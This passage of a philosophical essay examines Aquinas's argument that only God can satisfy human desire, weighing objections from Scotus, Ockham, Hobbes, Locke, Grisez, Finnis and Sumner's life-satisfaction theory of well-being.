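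Aquinas could say that such people are content only because they are not thinking about what they lack. Duns Scotus gives him some support by saying we know from experience that we can desire a greater good than any finite good we are shown. He is arguing against a view he finds in the Persian philosopher Avicenna, that a created spirit could find complete rest in the higher spirit that produced it. Scotus replies that if the lower spirit sees that the higher one is finite, it can think of something greater and love that instead. If it believes the higher one is infinite, its happiness depends on a mistake. If it cannot tell, it does not see the higher spirit perfectly, so its happiness is incomplete.

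This elegant argument moves too quickly from thinking of something greater to being dissatisfied. A father listening to his daughter play the piano knows there are better pianists, but he may not want to be listening to them. He can also want other things, such as lunch. That makes his good incomplete by Aquinas's definition, but it seems odd to call this a failure of the music or of his life.

The argument also has a logical gap. Even if every limited good leaves people wanting more, it does not follow that some other good would leave them wanting nothing. Each satisfied desire might be followed by another without end, just as every whole number is followed by a larger one.

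The third objector in article 8 argues that a finite good should be enough for happiness, because a human being is finite and natural desire does not reach beyond what a person can take in. Aquinas answers that whatever is in a person, including the happiness of the blessed, is finite, but the object a person knows and loves can be infinite.

Duns Scotus answers the same difficulty with an example about sight. In his example, a white surface is visible to ten degrees. A weak eye sees it to one degree and a better eye to all ten. A still sharper eye would also see all ten, but more perfectly, so the difference between the two better eyes lies in the act of seeing. A mind could therefore have an infinite object without being infinite itself. This removes one reason for thinking that God could not satisfy a human being, but it does not support the claim that only God could.

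### Whether a natural desire can be in vain

Aquinas argues that desire comes to an end somewhere because a natural desire cannot be in vain. Wang (2007), in *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God*, finds this principle in several of Aquinas's articles. When people see an effect, they naturally wonder about its cause, and Aquinas thinks they keep wondering until they know what the first cause of everything is. If no created mind could see God's essence, this desire would be in vain. Aquinas also argues that people can attain happiness because their intellect can grasp the complete good and their will can desire it.

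Wang traces the principle to Aristotle's account of nature, in which a natural desire is a thing's tendency towards whatever would complete it. A tendency towards something impossible would be a tendency towards nothing, and so would not be a desire. The principle does not guarantee that anyone will get what they want. A seedling in a cellar may die for lack of light even though light exists.

Garrigou-Lagrange goes further and turns the principle into a proof of God's existence. He argues that people naturally want unlimited good, so unlimited good must exist, and that to deny it is "absolute nonsense". He excludes desires that come from imagination or error.

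A modern critic can explain why hunger has a real object, food, without using Aristotle's principle. Animals that wanted to eat survived because there was food, so the desire evolved because its object existed. Restlessness has no such connection with an unlimited good. It might have helped people's ancestors by keeping them busy, whether or not anything could satisfy it completely. Someone who already believes that God made human nature has more reason to expect its desires to have an object, but cannot then use those desires to prove that God exists.

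Aquinas also faces a problem within his own system, because he holds that people naturally desire to see God and that no creature can do so by its natural powers. Wang calls this a paradox and thinks Aquinas deliberately keeps both claims. Aquinas says that nature did not give people fur or claws, but gave them reason and hands to make clothes and weapons. Similarly, it did not give them the means to reach happiness, but gave them free will, with which they can turn to God for help. He quotes Aristotle's remark that what we can do through our friends, we can in a sense do ourselves.

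Duns Scotus similarly answers that a capacity is not pointless just because nothing in ordinary nature can fulfill it, provided that something in the whole of reality can. Both answers are reasonable if there is a God who is willing to help. They show that the desire could be satisfied, but only by assuming that what would satisfy it exists.

Later Catholic theologians worried that the argument made God's help something that human nature was owed. The English Jesuit Joseph Rickaby discusses this worry in a note to *Of God and His Creatures*, his translation of the *Summa contra Gentiles*. He suggests that Aquinas would have answered it by conceding that people in a purely natural condition could be satisfied with indirect knowledge of God. God would still be the object of their happiness, as article 8 requires. But anyone who knew God only indirectly could still wonder what God was like,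 so this concession fits badly with the premise that happiness leaves nothing to desire.

### What Scotus denies

Duns Scotus agrees with Aquinas's conclusion. He holds that it is right to love only the last end for its own sake, and he calls God the natural end of human beings, though one they can reach only supernaturally. He denies that reason can establish this without revelation.

Duns Scotus opens the *Ordinatio* by asking whether people in their present state need some supernatural teaching. He answers yes, as Mann notes in *Duns Scotus, Demonstration, and Doctrine*. One of his reasons is that people who act for an end need to know distinctly what it is, and their natural powers do not tell them. We find out what a thing is for by observing what it does, but nothing that people do in this life shows that seeing God would suit their nature. If we could know the soul directly, we could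 work out its end, but for now we know it only through general concepts drawn from things we can sense.

Scotus then answers an argument that closely resembles article 8. The object of the intellect is being in general, God is the most perfect being, and a power comes to rest only in the best example of its object, so God is the end of the intellect. Scotus replies that we do not know by reason that the first premise is true. He thinks Avicenna accepted it partly for religious reasons, whereas Aristotle seems to have held that the intellect's object is the nature of things we can sense. This reply bears on article 8 because Aquinas supports his claim about the will there by comparing it with the intellect. Scotus uses a similar argument against Avicenna elsewhere, but there he takes the premise from Avicenna himself.

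Duns Scotus is equally strict about natural desire when he discusses whether reason can prove that the dead will rise. He says that "natural desire" can mean either an inclination built into a thing's nature or a wish that people form as soon as they think of something. In the first case, we have to show that the thing is capable of what it supposedly desires before we can say that it has the inclination, so arguing from the desire to the capability is circular. In the second, we have to show that people are not making a mistake, since everyone might wish for something impossible. He concludes that every argument from natural desire seems inconclusive.

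People's fear of death illustrates his point. It does not prove that they naturally want to live forever, since animals avoid death too. And a person who avoids death at any moment of life wants to live at that moment, but it does not follow that the person ever wants an infinite life.

He accepts that people naturally desire both happiness in general and the particular happiness that Christians believe in, but he denies that natural reason can know this. He also denies that reason can know that happiness is impossible in this life.

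In another question, Duns Scotus denies that the will necessarily wants the last end, even when a person thinks of it in general terms. If it did, he argues, it would also keep the mind on that end whenever it could, but people turn their thoughts from happiness as freely as from anything else. An opponent could reply that the will must want the end but need not want to think about it. Article 8, however, is about what would satisfy the will, and Aquinas's answer could be right even if people were free not to want what would satisfy them.

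### What Ockham denies

William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English philosopher and theologian, thought reason could prove even less about God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, he rejected all the supposed proofs of God's existence. Turner, in *History of Philosophy*, adds that Ockham thought reason could not prove that God is one or infinite, or that the individual soul is immortal. Freddoso, in *Ockham on Faith and Reason*, is more cautious. He calls Ockham less hopeful about reason than Aquinas or Scotus, but says Ockham, like them, separated truths about God that people can know naturally from those they cannot.

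God's infinity matters most for article 8. If reason could prove that there is a God but not that God's goodness is unlimited, premise 4 would still depend on faith.

In a passage that Freddoso translates, Ockham also says that nobody can take principles "merely on faith" and know the conclusions scientifically. Aquinas had compared theology to a science that borrows its principles from a higher one, as physicists rely on mathematics they have not proved themselves. Theologians borrow theirs from God and the saints in heaven, who can see that they are true. Ockham called it absurd to say that he knew a conclusion because somebody else knew the premises.

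He is right about knowledge in his strict sense. A tourist who trusts a guide about the age of a cathedral may be right to do so, but has not worked out its age. Similarly, someone who takes God's infinite goodness on faith also takes the conclusion of article 8 on faith, even if every step of the argument is valid. Aquinas grants that matters of faith are less evident to us, but thinks faith is more certain because it comes from God. That reply can reassure a believer but gives nobody else a reason to accept the argument.

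### If article 8 fails

Most of Aquinas's main arguments in the first six articles do not mention God. The table shows what a reader can still accept if they reject article 8 or do not believe in God.

| Article | What survives | What depends on God or on a complete good |
|---|---|---|
| 1, wealth | Money is worth having only for the sake of something else. | The contrast between riches and a highest good that people love more once they have it |
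| 2, honor | Deserved honor responds to an excellence that a person already has. | Little of the main argument |
| 3, fame | Praise can be false, and it does not create the good it praises. | The claim that happiness depends on glory with God |
| 4, power | People can use power well or badly, so its value depends on its use. | The argument that a happy person lacks no necessary good |
| 5, goods of the body | People want to stay alive in order to do things. | The claim that human beings exist for the sake of a higher good |
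| 6, pleasure | People usually take delight in something because it seems good to them. | The claim that there is a delight that follows the complete good |

The entries in the middle column are not all equally secure. The point about pleasure, for example, still needs an answer to hedonists.

Arguments against a good on the grounds that it leaves something to be desired lose the most force. If nothing could satisfy every desire, then wealth's failure to do so is no reason to prefer virtue or friendship to wealth. The argument that money is only a means avoids this problem, since it is still a reason to rank money below the things people use it for.

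Someone who accepts the first three steps of article 8 but does not believe in God must conclude that complete happiness is impossible. They could regard human life as a disappointment or decide that Aquinas set the standard too high. The second response seems more sensible, because people can tell a good life from a wretched one without knowing of any life that leaves nothing to desire. Scotus's imagined unbeliever takes this view and wants as much happiness as a mortal can have. The first six articles give him good reasons to look for it in what he does and understands rather than in his money or reputation.

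## The view that no single good could complete a life

Several philosophers go further than rejecting article 8 and think Aquinas asked the wrong question. In their view, no single good could complete a human life, so it is no surprise that wealth, honor, pleasure and the rest fail to.

### Hobbes on endless desire

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes takes this view in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the Difference of Manners". He denies that there is any last end or highest good of the kind "the old moral philosophers" wrote about.

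1. Desire is as much a part of life as sensation and imagination, so people whose desires had ended could not go on living.
2. The happiness of this life is therefore not the rest of a satisfied mind.
3. People do not want to enjoy something only once, for a moment. They want to be sure of getting whatever they will desire in the future.
4. Each thing they get is therefore a step towards the next, and happiness is "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another".

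Hobbes infers that everyone has a restless desire for more and more power, which ends only at death. This desire need not come from greed. A king might be content with moderate power if he could be sure of keeping it, but because he can't be sure, he makes laws at home and fights wars abroad to protect it. Once he feels secure, he wants something else, such as fame, ease or admiration for his skill in some art.

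This explains endless desire without appealing to the disappointment that Aquinas describes. A shopkeeper who has enough money for this year may want more because she is worried about next year, not because she has found money unsatisfying.

Hobbes's argument against a last end is weaker than he thinks. Aquinas says that happy people still want the good they have, and he identifies perfect happiness with an activity. A man listening to his favorite song still wants to hear it, though he is not trying to get anything further. Hobbes is also describing only this life, and Aquinas agrees that nobody's desires are all satisfied in it.

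Hobbes probably means in step 4 that people enjoy one thing and then want another, such as dinner tonight and a concert tomorrow. Aquinas allows such series to be endless, because nobody eats the dinner for the sake of the concert. If Hobbes instead means that each thing is worth having only as a means to the next, he faces Aquinas's objection that nobody would then have a reason to want anything.

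Hobbes says that everyone's voluntary actions aim at getting and securing a contented life. That is a last end of a sort, though a very general one. But he denies that anything a person could get would end the pursuit.

### Locke on taste

John Locke, a younger contemporary of Hobbes, makes fun of the question of what the highest good is. In book II, chapter 21 of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (IntraText edition), he says the ancient philosophers who asked whether it was riches, bodily pleasure, virtue or contemplation might as well have argued about whether apples, plums or nuts taste best.

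1. Everyone wants happiness, which in its full extent is the greatest pleasure a person is capable of.
2. Things are good because they tend to produce pleasure or reduce pain.
3. Different things please different people, just as some love cheese or lobster and others find them disgusting.
4. The things that make people happiest therefore differ from person to person, and no one of them is the highest good for everybody.

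Locke approves of a doctor who told a patient with sore eyes that wine was good for him if he enjoyed drinking more than seeing, and bad for him if he didn't.

Locke's conclusion depends on hedonism as well as on differences in taste. In Aquinas's terms, Locke thinks that attainment is pleasure for everyone, while the thing that provides it varies. He therefore answers Aquinas's question by choosing pleasure, and the arguments about hedonism apply to him too. Without hedonism, differences in taste prove much less. People who disagree about lobster all need protein, and friendship or knowledge might similarly be good for people whatever their tastes.

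Aquinas had also compared happiness with taste, but he concluded that the sweetest thing is whatever most pleases a person with good taste. He and Locke disagree about what makes one person's taste better than another's. Locke grants that people can spoil their own palates by choosing too hastily, and he tells them to suit their tastes to "the true intrinsic good or ill that is in things". But he recognizes a spoiled palate by the suffering it leads to, and he thinks a present pleasure is exactly as great as it feels, so nobody can be wrong about it. Aquinas thinks a person could enjoy something for a lifetime and still be wrong about it.

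Locke also limits the comparison with fruit to the case where people have nothing to hope for after death. In that case they could choose different things and all choose rightly, like bees that love flowers and beetles that love other food. Locke himself believed in an afterlife whose endless happiness or misery outweighed every pleasure and pain of this life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* quotes a later passage of the *Essay* in which he says that human beings are "fitted to search out their Summum Bonum", or highest good. So he dismisses the question only on the assumption that this life is all there is, and readers who make that assumption can use his argument without the restriction.

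Another of Locke's arguments threatens Aquinas more, because it attacks the idea that happiness leaves nothing to desire. Locke says that pain always troubles people, but a missing good troubles them only if they have come to think of it as part of their happiness. Otherwise everyone would always be infinitely miserable, since everyone lacks infinitely many goods. A scholar can admit that fine food is a great pleasure, and a lover of food can admit the same about learning, without either missing what the other has. Locke adds that many people would happily stay in this world forever given a steady supply of modest pleasures, even though they think heaven is possible and would be far better.

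Aquinas could reply that people who knowingly do without a greater good, and do not mind, are content but not completely happy. That is true by his definition. But if people can be content in this way, they do not need a complete good to satisfy their desires, and he needs some other reason to make completeness a test of happiness.

### Where purposes end

Aquinas's case for a single last end starts from the claim that every series of purposes must stop somewhere. A familiar objection is that this does not show that they all stop in the same place. Someone who thinks it does has committed a fallacy called a quantifier shift. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, reports that the British philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, among others, accused Aristotle of it. The fallacy consists in moving from the first of these claims to the second:

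- For every action, there is some end for which people do it.
- There is some end for which people do every action.

Suppose that on Saturday a woman cycles to the pool because swimming keeps her healthy, phones her brother because she loves him, and practises the cello because she likes playing it. Each series of purposes comes to an end, but one ends with her health, another with her brother and the third with music. The claim that all of a person's purposes lead to a single final good therefore seems to be false of her Saturday.

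In *Intention*, Anscombe criticizes Aristotle's proof but keeps a weaker conclusion, that there can be no intentional action without some chains of reasons. Others doubt that Aristotle made the mistake. Feser (2011), in *On some alleged quantifier shift fallacies, Part III*, questions whether the one-sentence version of the argument that critics attack is what Aristotle wrote. Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, reads the passage as a conditional: if people do not choose everything for the sake of something further, and if there is one end for which they want all the others, then that end is the highest good. On this reading, Aristotle supposes that there is a single end and tries to justify it later, rather than inferring it from the fact that each series stops.

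Aquinas is easier to defend because he treats the claims separately. Freddoso's notes on the *Treatise on Beatitude* point out that article 4 of question 1 seems to show only that each human act has a last end. Aquinas argues in article 5 that each person has just one, and in article 7 he asks whether everyone shares it. He therefore avoids the fallacy of inferring a single last end from the fact that each act has one, but his case depends heavily on the argument in article 5.

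Aquinas's argument that two last ends would each be incomplete assumes that people want some good as their complete good. He supports this by saying that everything tends towards its own completion. But a cellist may want to be healthy, talk to her brother and play the cello without wanting anything as her complete good.

Finnis finds a reply in Aquinas. However good something is, a person can always ask whether having it would make life fully satisfactory. The question makes sense even if nobody can describe such a life, and asking it shows that health or music alone would not be enough. But being able to ask the question does not give the cellist a further motive. Similarly, a man can ask whether his house is perfect even if he bought it because it was near the station.

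### A last end with parts

In 2001, the Catholic moral theologian Germain Grisez gave examples of people who seem to have more than one last end, including a politician who lives for both power and sexual pleasure. The philosopher Scott MacDonald replied in *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends* (2001). According to Grisez's *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings* (2008), MacDonald takes the single last end to be "something general and abstract", such as happiness or living well. On this view, the politician's two goals are what he thinks living well consists of.

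This would also address the cellist's case. Health, her brother and music can all be parts of living well, and living well is not a fourth goal, just as a good meal is not an extra dish.

W. H. Marshner, another of Grisez's critics, defined the end more precisely as a set of goods that a person would find complete. He distinguished this set from the arrangement by which the person hopes to get those goods, such as becoming rich or going to heaven. A person can try several arrangements at once while wanting a single set.

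Grisez objects that this is not what Aquinas meant. Article 5 mentions gluttons who make a god of their bellies, and a glutton's end is concrete. Grisez is right that Aquinas meant particular things that people take to be their complete good. But in the same article, Aquinas says the thinkers Augustine described took four goods together as one complete good, so he accepted that a last end can be a set. Grisez came to agree that this accounts for the politician, whose end is power and pleasure together.

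If any collection of goals can count as one end, this repair leaves the claim that each person has only one last end with very little content. The politician cannot use it to decide what to do when an affair threatens his career. To guide his choices, the collection needs some order that settles which goods matter more or when one should give way to another, and Article 5 does not supply one.

Grisez thinks one of his examples still holds. It involves a venial sin, which in Catholic teaching is a minor sin that does not destroy a person's love of God. Miriam, a devout mother, lives for the sake of God's kingdom, even when she is buying groceries and not thinking about it. Her twin sister has had a botched abortion and told their mother that the surgery that followed was for something else. When their mother asks Miriam for the truth, Miriam lies. She believes the lie displeases God, so she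 cannot be telling it for God's sake. She tells it to protect her relationship with her sister, and Grisez concludes that this relationship is a last end for her, in addition to God's kingdom.

Aquinas says that people who sin in this way still refer what they want to God by habit. Grisez answers persuasively that a habit can explain why Miriam shops for God's sake without thinking of God, but not why she does something she knows cannot serve God. One could say that her real end is a set containing both God and her sister, but Aquinas cannot, because he holds that her last end is still God alone. The example is therefore a bigger problem for Aquinas's own position than for the view that a last end can have parts.

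### Several basic goods

Grisez also argues that people who see God would still desire something. Catholics ask the saints, who already see God, to pray for them, and nobody can sincerely pray for something without wanting it.

Grisez's best argument concerns bodies and friends. Aquinas says that a soul can be perfectly happy without its body, and that it would be happy with God even if no other soul existed. Yet he also says that the body and the company of friends contribute to the well-being of perfect happiness. Grisez replies that nothing can improve what is already perfect. Finnis had drawn a similar conclusion from the same passages, in which he thinks Aquinas effectively concedes that perfect happiness contains many goods. Aquinas could say that the soul already has the good it wants and would only like to have it more fully, but then the soul still has something to desire.

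Grisez and Finnis think that human fulfillment consists of several basic goods. In *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* (2001), Grisez explains the idea with people who diet to reduce their cholesterol. They want lower cholesterol only because it helps them stay alive and healthy, whereas life and health can be a person's ultimate reason for doing something. The list in his 2008 article has seven entries:

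- being alive, healthy and physically whole
- work and play that call for skill
- knowledge and the experience of beauty
- a good relationship with God
- good relationships with other people
- inner harmony, so that what a person thinks, feels, chooses and does fit together
- marriage and parenthood

Finnis denies that any basic good is highest in the sense that the others are only means to it or are easier to do without. Aquinas himself ranks intellectual virtues below moral ones when it comes to action, although he gives contemplation first place in happiness. Finnis also sees no reason to think there is only one appropriate way to combine the goods, or that anyone could measure the different ways on a single scale. Suppose a biologist has to choose between a research post abroad and staying near her elderly father. Either choice gives her something the other cannot replace. She can still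 choose badly, for instance by forgetting her father altogether, but she cannot work out the answer by adding up amounts of good.

The essay *Ethics Without God?* defends the more traditional view that human goods form a hierarchy, ordered both to one another and to the last end. Some goods are easy to rank without a common scale. Money, for example, ranks below food because people use it to buy food. But a biologist can value her research and her father without valuing either for the sake of the other. To rank them, a defender of the hierarchy has to appeal to the last end, which is what the two sides disagree about.

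Grisez argues that people should want other people's good for its own sake and include it in their last end, rather than simply collect basic goods for themselves. He reasons from marriage, which can be happy only if each spouse wants it to be good for the other. He calls this last end "integral communal fulfillment", meaning God's good together with the flourishing of created persons in all the basic goods. No one can bring it about alone, but people can contribute to it, as those who work to eradicate a disease can intend everybody's health. Finnis is more cautious. He thinks that complete human fulfillment in this life is an ideal that guides choices, not a goal that anyone could reach.

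Finnis and Grisez both hope that God will make it real. Finnis compares living well in this life to an orchestra's years of practice for a symphony. The practice is already part of what the players are trying to achieve, whereas the work that earns someone a beach holiday is not part of the holiday. Grisez expects the happiness of God's kingdom to keep growing forever. Like Hobbes, he denies that people will ever have nothing more to desire. But the people he describes keep the goods they have and share them, whereas the people Hobbes describes compete for riches, honor and power and often end up fighting.

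Grisez's view also gives friendship a place in the last end itself. He still holds that there is one last end for everybody, but he gives up the claim that this end consists in God alone and would satisfy every desire.

### What happens to the elimination

Aquinas tests wealth, honor, fame, power, health and pleasure separately. Even if he is right about each, happiness might consist in several of them together, a possibility that only article 8 rules out.

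A combination of goods does better on some of Aquinas's tests than any of them does alone. A wealthy person can still lack wisdom or health, but a life that includes wisdom, health, friends, enjoyment and enough money lacks none of these. Such a life would still fail the test of stability, since illness or war could end it. Whether that matters depends on whether happiness has to be perfect.

| View | What happiness is | Wealth | Pleasure |
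|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas, on perfect happiness | seeing God | not needed | follows from happiness |
| Hobbes | continual success in getting what one desires | a kind of power, which helps to secure future desires | one of the things people desire in turn |
| Locke | the greatest pleasure | a source of happiness for those it pleases | happiness itself |
| Marshner | a set of goods that a person finds complete | usually a way of getting the goods in the set | a possible part |
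| Grisez | a shared fulfillment in all the basic goods | a means | not on the list, though play and aesthetic experience are |

Wealth is not the whole of happiness on any of these views, and on most it is a means to something else. The role of pleasure varies much more, from being the whole of happiness to not being listed separately.

Aquinas's account of imperfect happiness is closer to these views than his account of perfect happiness. Stenberg takes both kinds of happiness to mean doing and enjoying genuinely good activities. Perfect happiness consists in only one kind of activity, but the work of a nurse, a parent, a plumber or a landscaper could contribute to happiness in this life. On this reading, enjoyment is part of happiness in this life, but it is not enough without an activity worth enjoying.

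The tests can rank goods as well as eliminate them. According to *Thomas Aquinas's Political Science* (2024), Aquinas argues that virtuous activity is better than other earthly goods because it comes closest to having the features of happiness, such as self-sufficiency and continuity, though it has none of them perfectly. This ranking does not depend on whether anyone will ever see God, but it assumes that those features are marks of a good life, which Hobbes would not accept.

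People who believe in several basic goods still have to decide which goods belong on the list. Grisez says that everyone naturally knows the basic goods, but an ambitious politician might say the same about honor and power, which Grisez leaves out. Aquinas's separate arguments against each candidate help here. If money is worth having only for what it buys, and power only for what people do with it, then neither is a basic good. The case against honor is weaker, and a list that includes good relationships may already have a place for deserved recognition.

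## The view that happiness is being satisfied with one's life

Aquinas's list leaves out an answer that many people would give today, that happiness is being satisfied with one's life. The standard modern list leaves it out too. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction theories*, philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in recognizing only three plausible theories of well-being. Hedonists say that well-being is pleasure, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and a third group lists several goods, such as knowledge and friendship. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), the institute argues that there is room for a fourth, because a person's judgment of her own life can be the basis of a theory just as feelings and desires can.

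A person's judgment of how satisfied she is with her life can differ from how she feels day to day. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood describes a woman with a busy career who thinks her life meets her ideals, although she is always anxious, annoyed or exhausted. Countries can show a similar gap. Stenberg mentions rankings in which the United States came 14th for satisfaction but 57th for felt experience.

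### The person's own authority

The philosopher L. W. Sumner gives the best-known defense of the view. In the article *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, he says my life is going well for me when I can endorse it "in terms of my own priorities". He objects that hedonists override these priorities by telling people to prefer whatever feels better. A novelist may care more about finishing her book than about enjoying herself, and Sumner thinks that is for her to decide.

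In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), Sumner adds two conditions. A person's satisfaction must be informed, meaning that no further information would change her verdict on her life. It must also be autonomous, and so not a product of indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner calls satisfaction that meets both conditions authentic happiness. Petersen (2008) examines the conditions in detail in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*

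Desire theorists also start from the person's own attitudes. Heathwood imagines Ira, who keeps up friendships in his twenties because people have told him to. He never enjoys or wants them, and they never get him anything else he wants. Heathwood thinks they do him no good. He concludes that friendship is good for people because they want and enjoy it, not the other way around.

Ira's case suggests that a good must appeal to a person in some way before it can benefit him, but does not show that whatever appeals to him is good for him. Aquinas accepts something like the first claim, since he says nobody could be perfectly happy without delight.

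Desire theories also face a problem that life satisfaction theories avoid. In an example of Parfit's, a man meets a sick stranger and strongly hopes she will recover. She does, but he never hears about it. His desire has been fulfilled, yet his life seems no better. Sumner therefore says nothing can benefit people unless it affects their experience. Heathwood solves the problem by counting only desires that a person believes have been fulfilled. He does not accept the life satisfaction theory, partly because people who live in the moment may never judge their lives as a whole, although many of them seem happy.

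Survey researchers give a more practical reason for asking people about their own lives. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach as nominally value-neutral because it lets individuals decide for themselves what well-being is. Researchers therefore do not have to choose between different ideas of a good life, such as a nun's and a banker's.

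The claim that people are the best authority on their own lives can mean two things. It can mean that they are in the best position to know how their lives are going, as a patient is in the best position to know where it hurts, though her saying so doesn't make it hurt. It can also mean that their judgment settles the matter, as a customer's word settles what she is ordering. Researchers who use surveys need only the first kind of authority, while Sumner gives people something closer to the second. Aquinas could accept that people usually know a good deal about their own lives and still deny that their approval makes those lives good.

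### How close Aquinas comes

Aquinas defines the last end partly as something that leaves nothing else to want. In question 5, article 8, of the *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that a person's complete good is whatever entirely satisfies the will, so to desire happiness is to desire that one's will be satisfied, which everyone does. But not everyone knows what would satisfy them, so he says that in another sense not everyone desires the thing in which happiness consists.

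Heathwood names Aquinas and Augustine among the early writers who touched on the desire theory. He also classes Aquinas as a perfectionist, someone who thinks people do well by developing their nature. The two descriptions are compatible because Aquinas believes that what completes human nature is also what people most deeply want.

### Wanting nothing wrongly

One of the objections in article 8 uses a formula from Augustine's *On the Trinity*, which says that happy people have all the good things they want and want nothing bad. Augustine wonders why people who cannot have both would rather get everything they want than want the right things. He thinks they have chosen badly, because a wicked desire makes people wretched and the power to fulfill it makes them more wretched.

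The objector argues that not everyone wants happiness as Augustine defines it, because some people want bad things and are glad to want them. Aquinas replies that the first half of the formula, having all that one desires, is enough if it refers to what people desire by nature, since only the complete good satisfies natural desire.Doing so is not enough if it refers to whatever people think they want, because getting some of those things prevents them from having what they naturally desire. A man who wants to win every argument with his wife, for example, may get his way and lose her affection. Augustine added the second half, desiring nothing bad, to exclude such desires.

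So Aquinas holds that wrong desires are bad because they get in the way of other things the person wants, not simply because they break a rule. Sumner could agree about the husband, who may well regret his victories. But he and Aquinas would disagree about a person who has no regrets. Aquinas understands natural desire as a tendency towards whatever would complete a person, so people can have it without ever noticing or approving of it.

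For Aquinas, then, complete satisfaction is a mark of the complete good, but it does not make anything good. He argues for this in Question 1. The first thing anyone sees cannot be the act of seeing, because seeing always requires something visible. In the same way, the first thing anyone wants cannot be an act of the will, because willing always requires something to will. A woman who is satisfied with her life must likewise be satisfied with something in it, such as her work or her children.

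This argument shows that satisfaction cannot be the only thing people want, but it does not refute Sumner. He can agree that the woman wants good work and happy children, and still say that these benefit her because she endorses a life that contains them.

Sumner also denies that any objective standard could replace the person's own. Badhwar, in *Happiness*, summarizes Sumner's argument as a dilemma. A standard requiring that a life be truly good for the person living it is circular, while a standard of morality or human excellence is inadequate because a virtuous or highly accomplished person might still be doing badly. Badhwar thinks the argument fails. Aquinas would try to answer the second objection by appealing to natural desire, since on his view people who lack the goods that complete them also lack something they want. This answer depends on how well we know what people naturally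 desire, and Duns Scotus doubted that we could learn much about this through reason.

### People who expect little

People can also become satisfied by wanting less. Augustine quotes the Roman playwright Terence, who advised those who cannot have what they want to want what they can have. Augustine considers this sensible advice for a miserable man, since it will make him less miserable, but denies that it will make the man happy.

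Philosophers now use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have adjusted to their circumstances. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want less. The fox's desires change without his noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach.

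The Indian economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, he says that a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife may learn to take pleasure "in small mercies" to survive. Sen thinks it is a serious mistake to conclude that such people have lost little. He adds that measuring fulfilled desires does not help, because very deprived people "lack the courage to desire much". The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum responds to such cases with a list of goods that she thinks people need even if they have learned to live without them, including health, bodily integrity, emotional attachment and play.

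Heathwood answers that almost nobody adapts completely to being a beggar, so a beggar who finds steady work will nearly always have a better life by his own standards. And if deprived people want very little, they have few fulfilled desires, and would have more if they came to want more and got it.

The second answer suits a theory that adds up fulfilled desires, but it does not help the life satisfaction theory, on which people judge their lives by their own standards. A housewife who has lowered her standards far enough could rate her life ten out of ten, so a better life could not raise her score.

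Sumner therefore relies on autonomy. He says that such people never had the opportunity to form values of their own, so their satisfaction is not really theirs and does not count. He does not regard their values as "objectively mistaken".

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that being satisfied is not enough. The housewife's answer does not reveal how she came to be satisfied, so somebody has to find that out before deciding how much weight to give it. Petersen notes that Sumner does not fully explain what autonomy is. The theory also shows that her own rating is unreliable, but not how badly off she is. To settle that, we would have to ask what she would say if she had been free to form her own values, and there may be no definite answer.

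Sumner has not conceded that some goods are good for everybody. Suppose a well-educated woman considers many ways of living and chooses to count blades of grass, a pastime from one of Rawls's examples. If she is informed, autonomous and satisfied, Sumner has to say that she is doing well. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism.

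The beggar is also a problem for Augustine's formula. Taken literally, it implies that he is happy, since he has the little he wants and there is nothing wicked about wanting a bowl of rice and a dry place to sleep. Only Aquinas's reading implies that he is not happy, because on that reading he naturally desires goods that he has stopped hoping for. Adaptive preferences therefore give Aquinas a good reason to prefer his own reading to the literal one.

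A monk who has given up his property may own as little as the beggar and be just as content. Sumner would distinguish them by how they came to want so little, and Aquinas by what they have, since the monk may have friends, learning and enough to eat. Both explanations are plausible, but neither seems sufficient. We would have doubts about the monk's contentment if he had been brainwashed into his vocation, even if he lacked nothing on Nussbaum's list. A beggar who had freely chosen to live without medicine or company would still seem to be missing something.

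### People who are satisfied by mistake

A businessman dies thoroughly satisfied with his life, believing that his family loves him, his neighbors respect him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner was stealing from the firm.

Sumner says the deceived businessman's satisfaction does not show that he was doing well, because it was not informed. He points out that people who discover such a deception feel hurt and angry, which is evidence that they cared about how things were and not only how they seemed. But he thinks it would be "excessively puritanical" to say that reality is always better for us than illusion. If the businessman learned the truth, he could decide that his life had been a farce or that it had been great anyway, and Sumner thinks neither reaction would be incorrect.

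Sumner concedes that the businessman can be wrong about how his life is going, but treats him as the final authority once he knows the facts. This creates a difficulty if he changes his mind. He might be furious on the day he finds out and forgiving ten years later, with the same information both times. Petersen objects that it is unclear which of these verdicts should count.

Petersen also offers a case in which the mistake is unpleasant. A stranger points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away, and you believe the gun is real. Your misery was uninformed, so Sumner's theory seems to imply that you were not badly off while he was counting, which is hard to believe.

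Aquinas handles both cases more simply. In question 5, article 4, he argues that a happy person must be sure of never losing the good he has, and that this belief must be true, because a false opinion is an evil for the intellect. By that standard, the businessman was not perfectly happy, whatever he might have said later. Aquinas also thinks that fear of losing a good spoils happiness, so he can count the terror as bad even though the gun was a toy.

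However, Aquinas's standard excludes every false belief, even one about the number of bones in one's hand. That may be reasonable for perfect happiness, but it does not help us decide which mistakes matter in this life. Sumner's condition is more useful for that purpose because it covers only the parts of life that clearly matter to the person.

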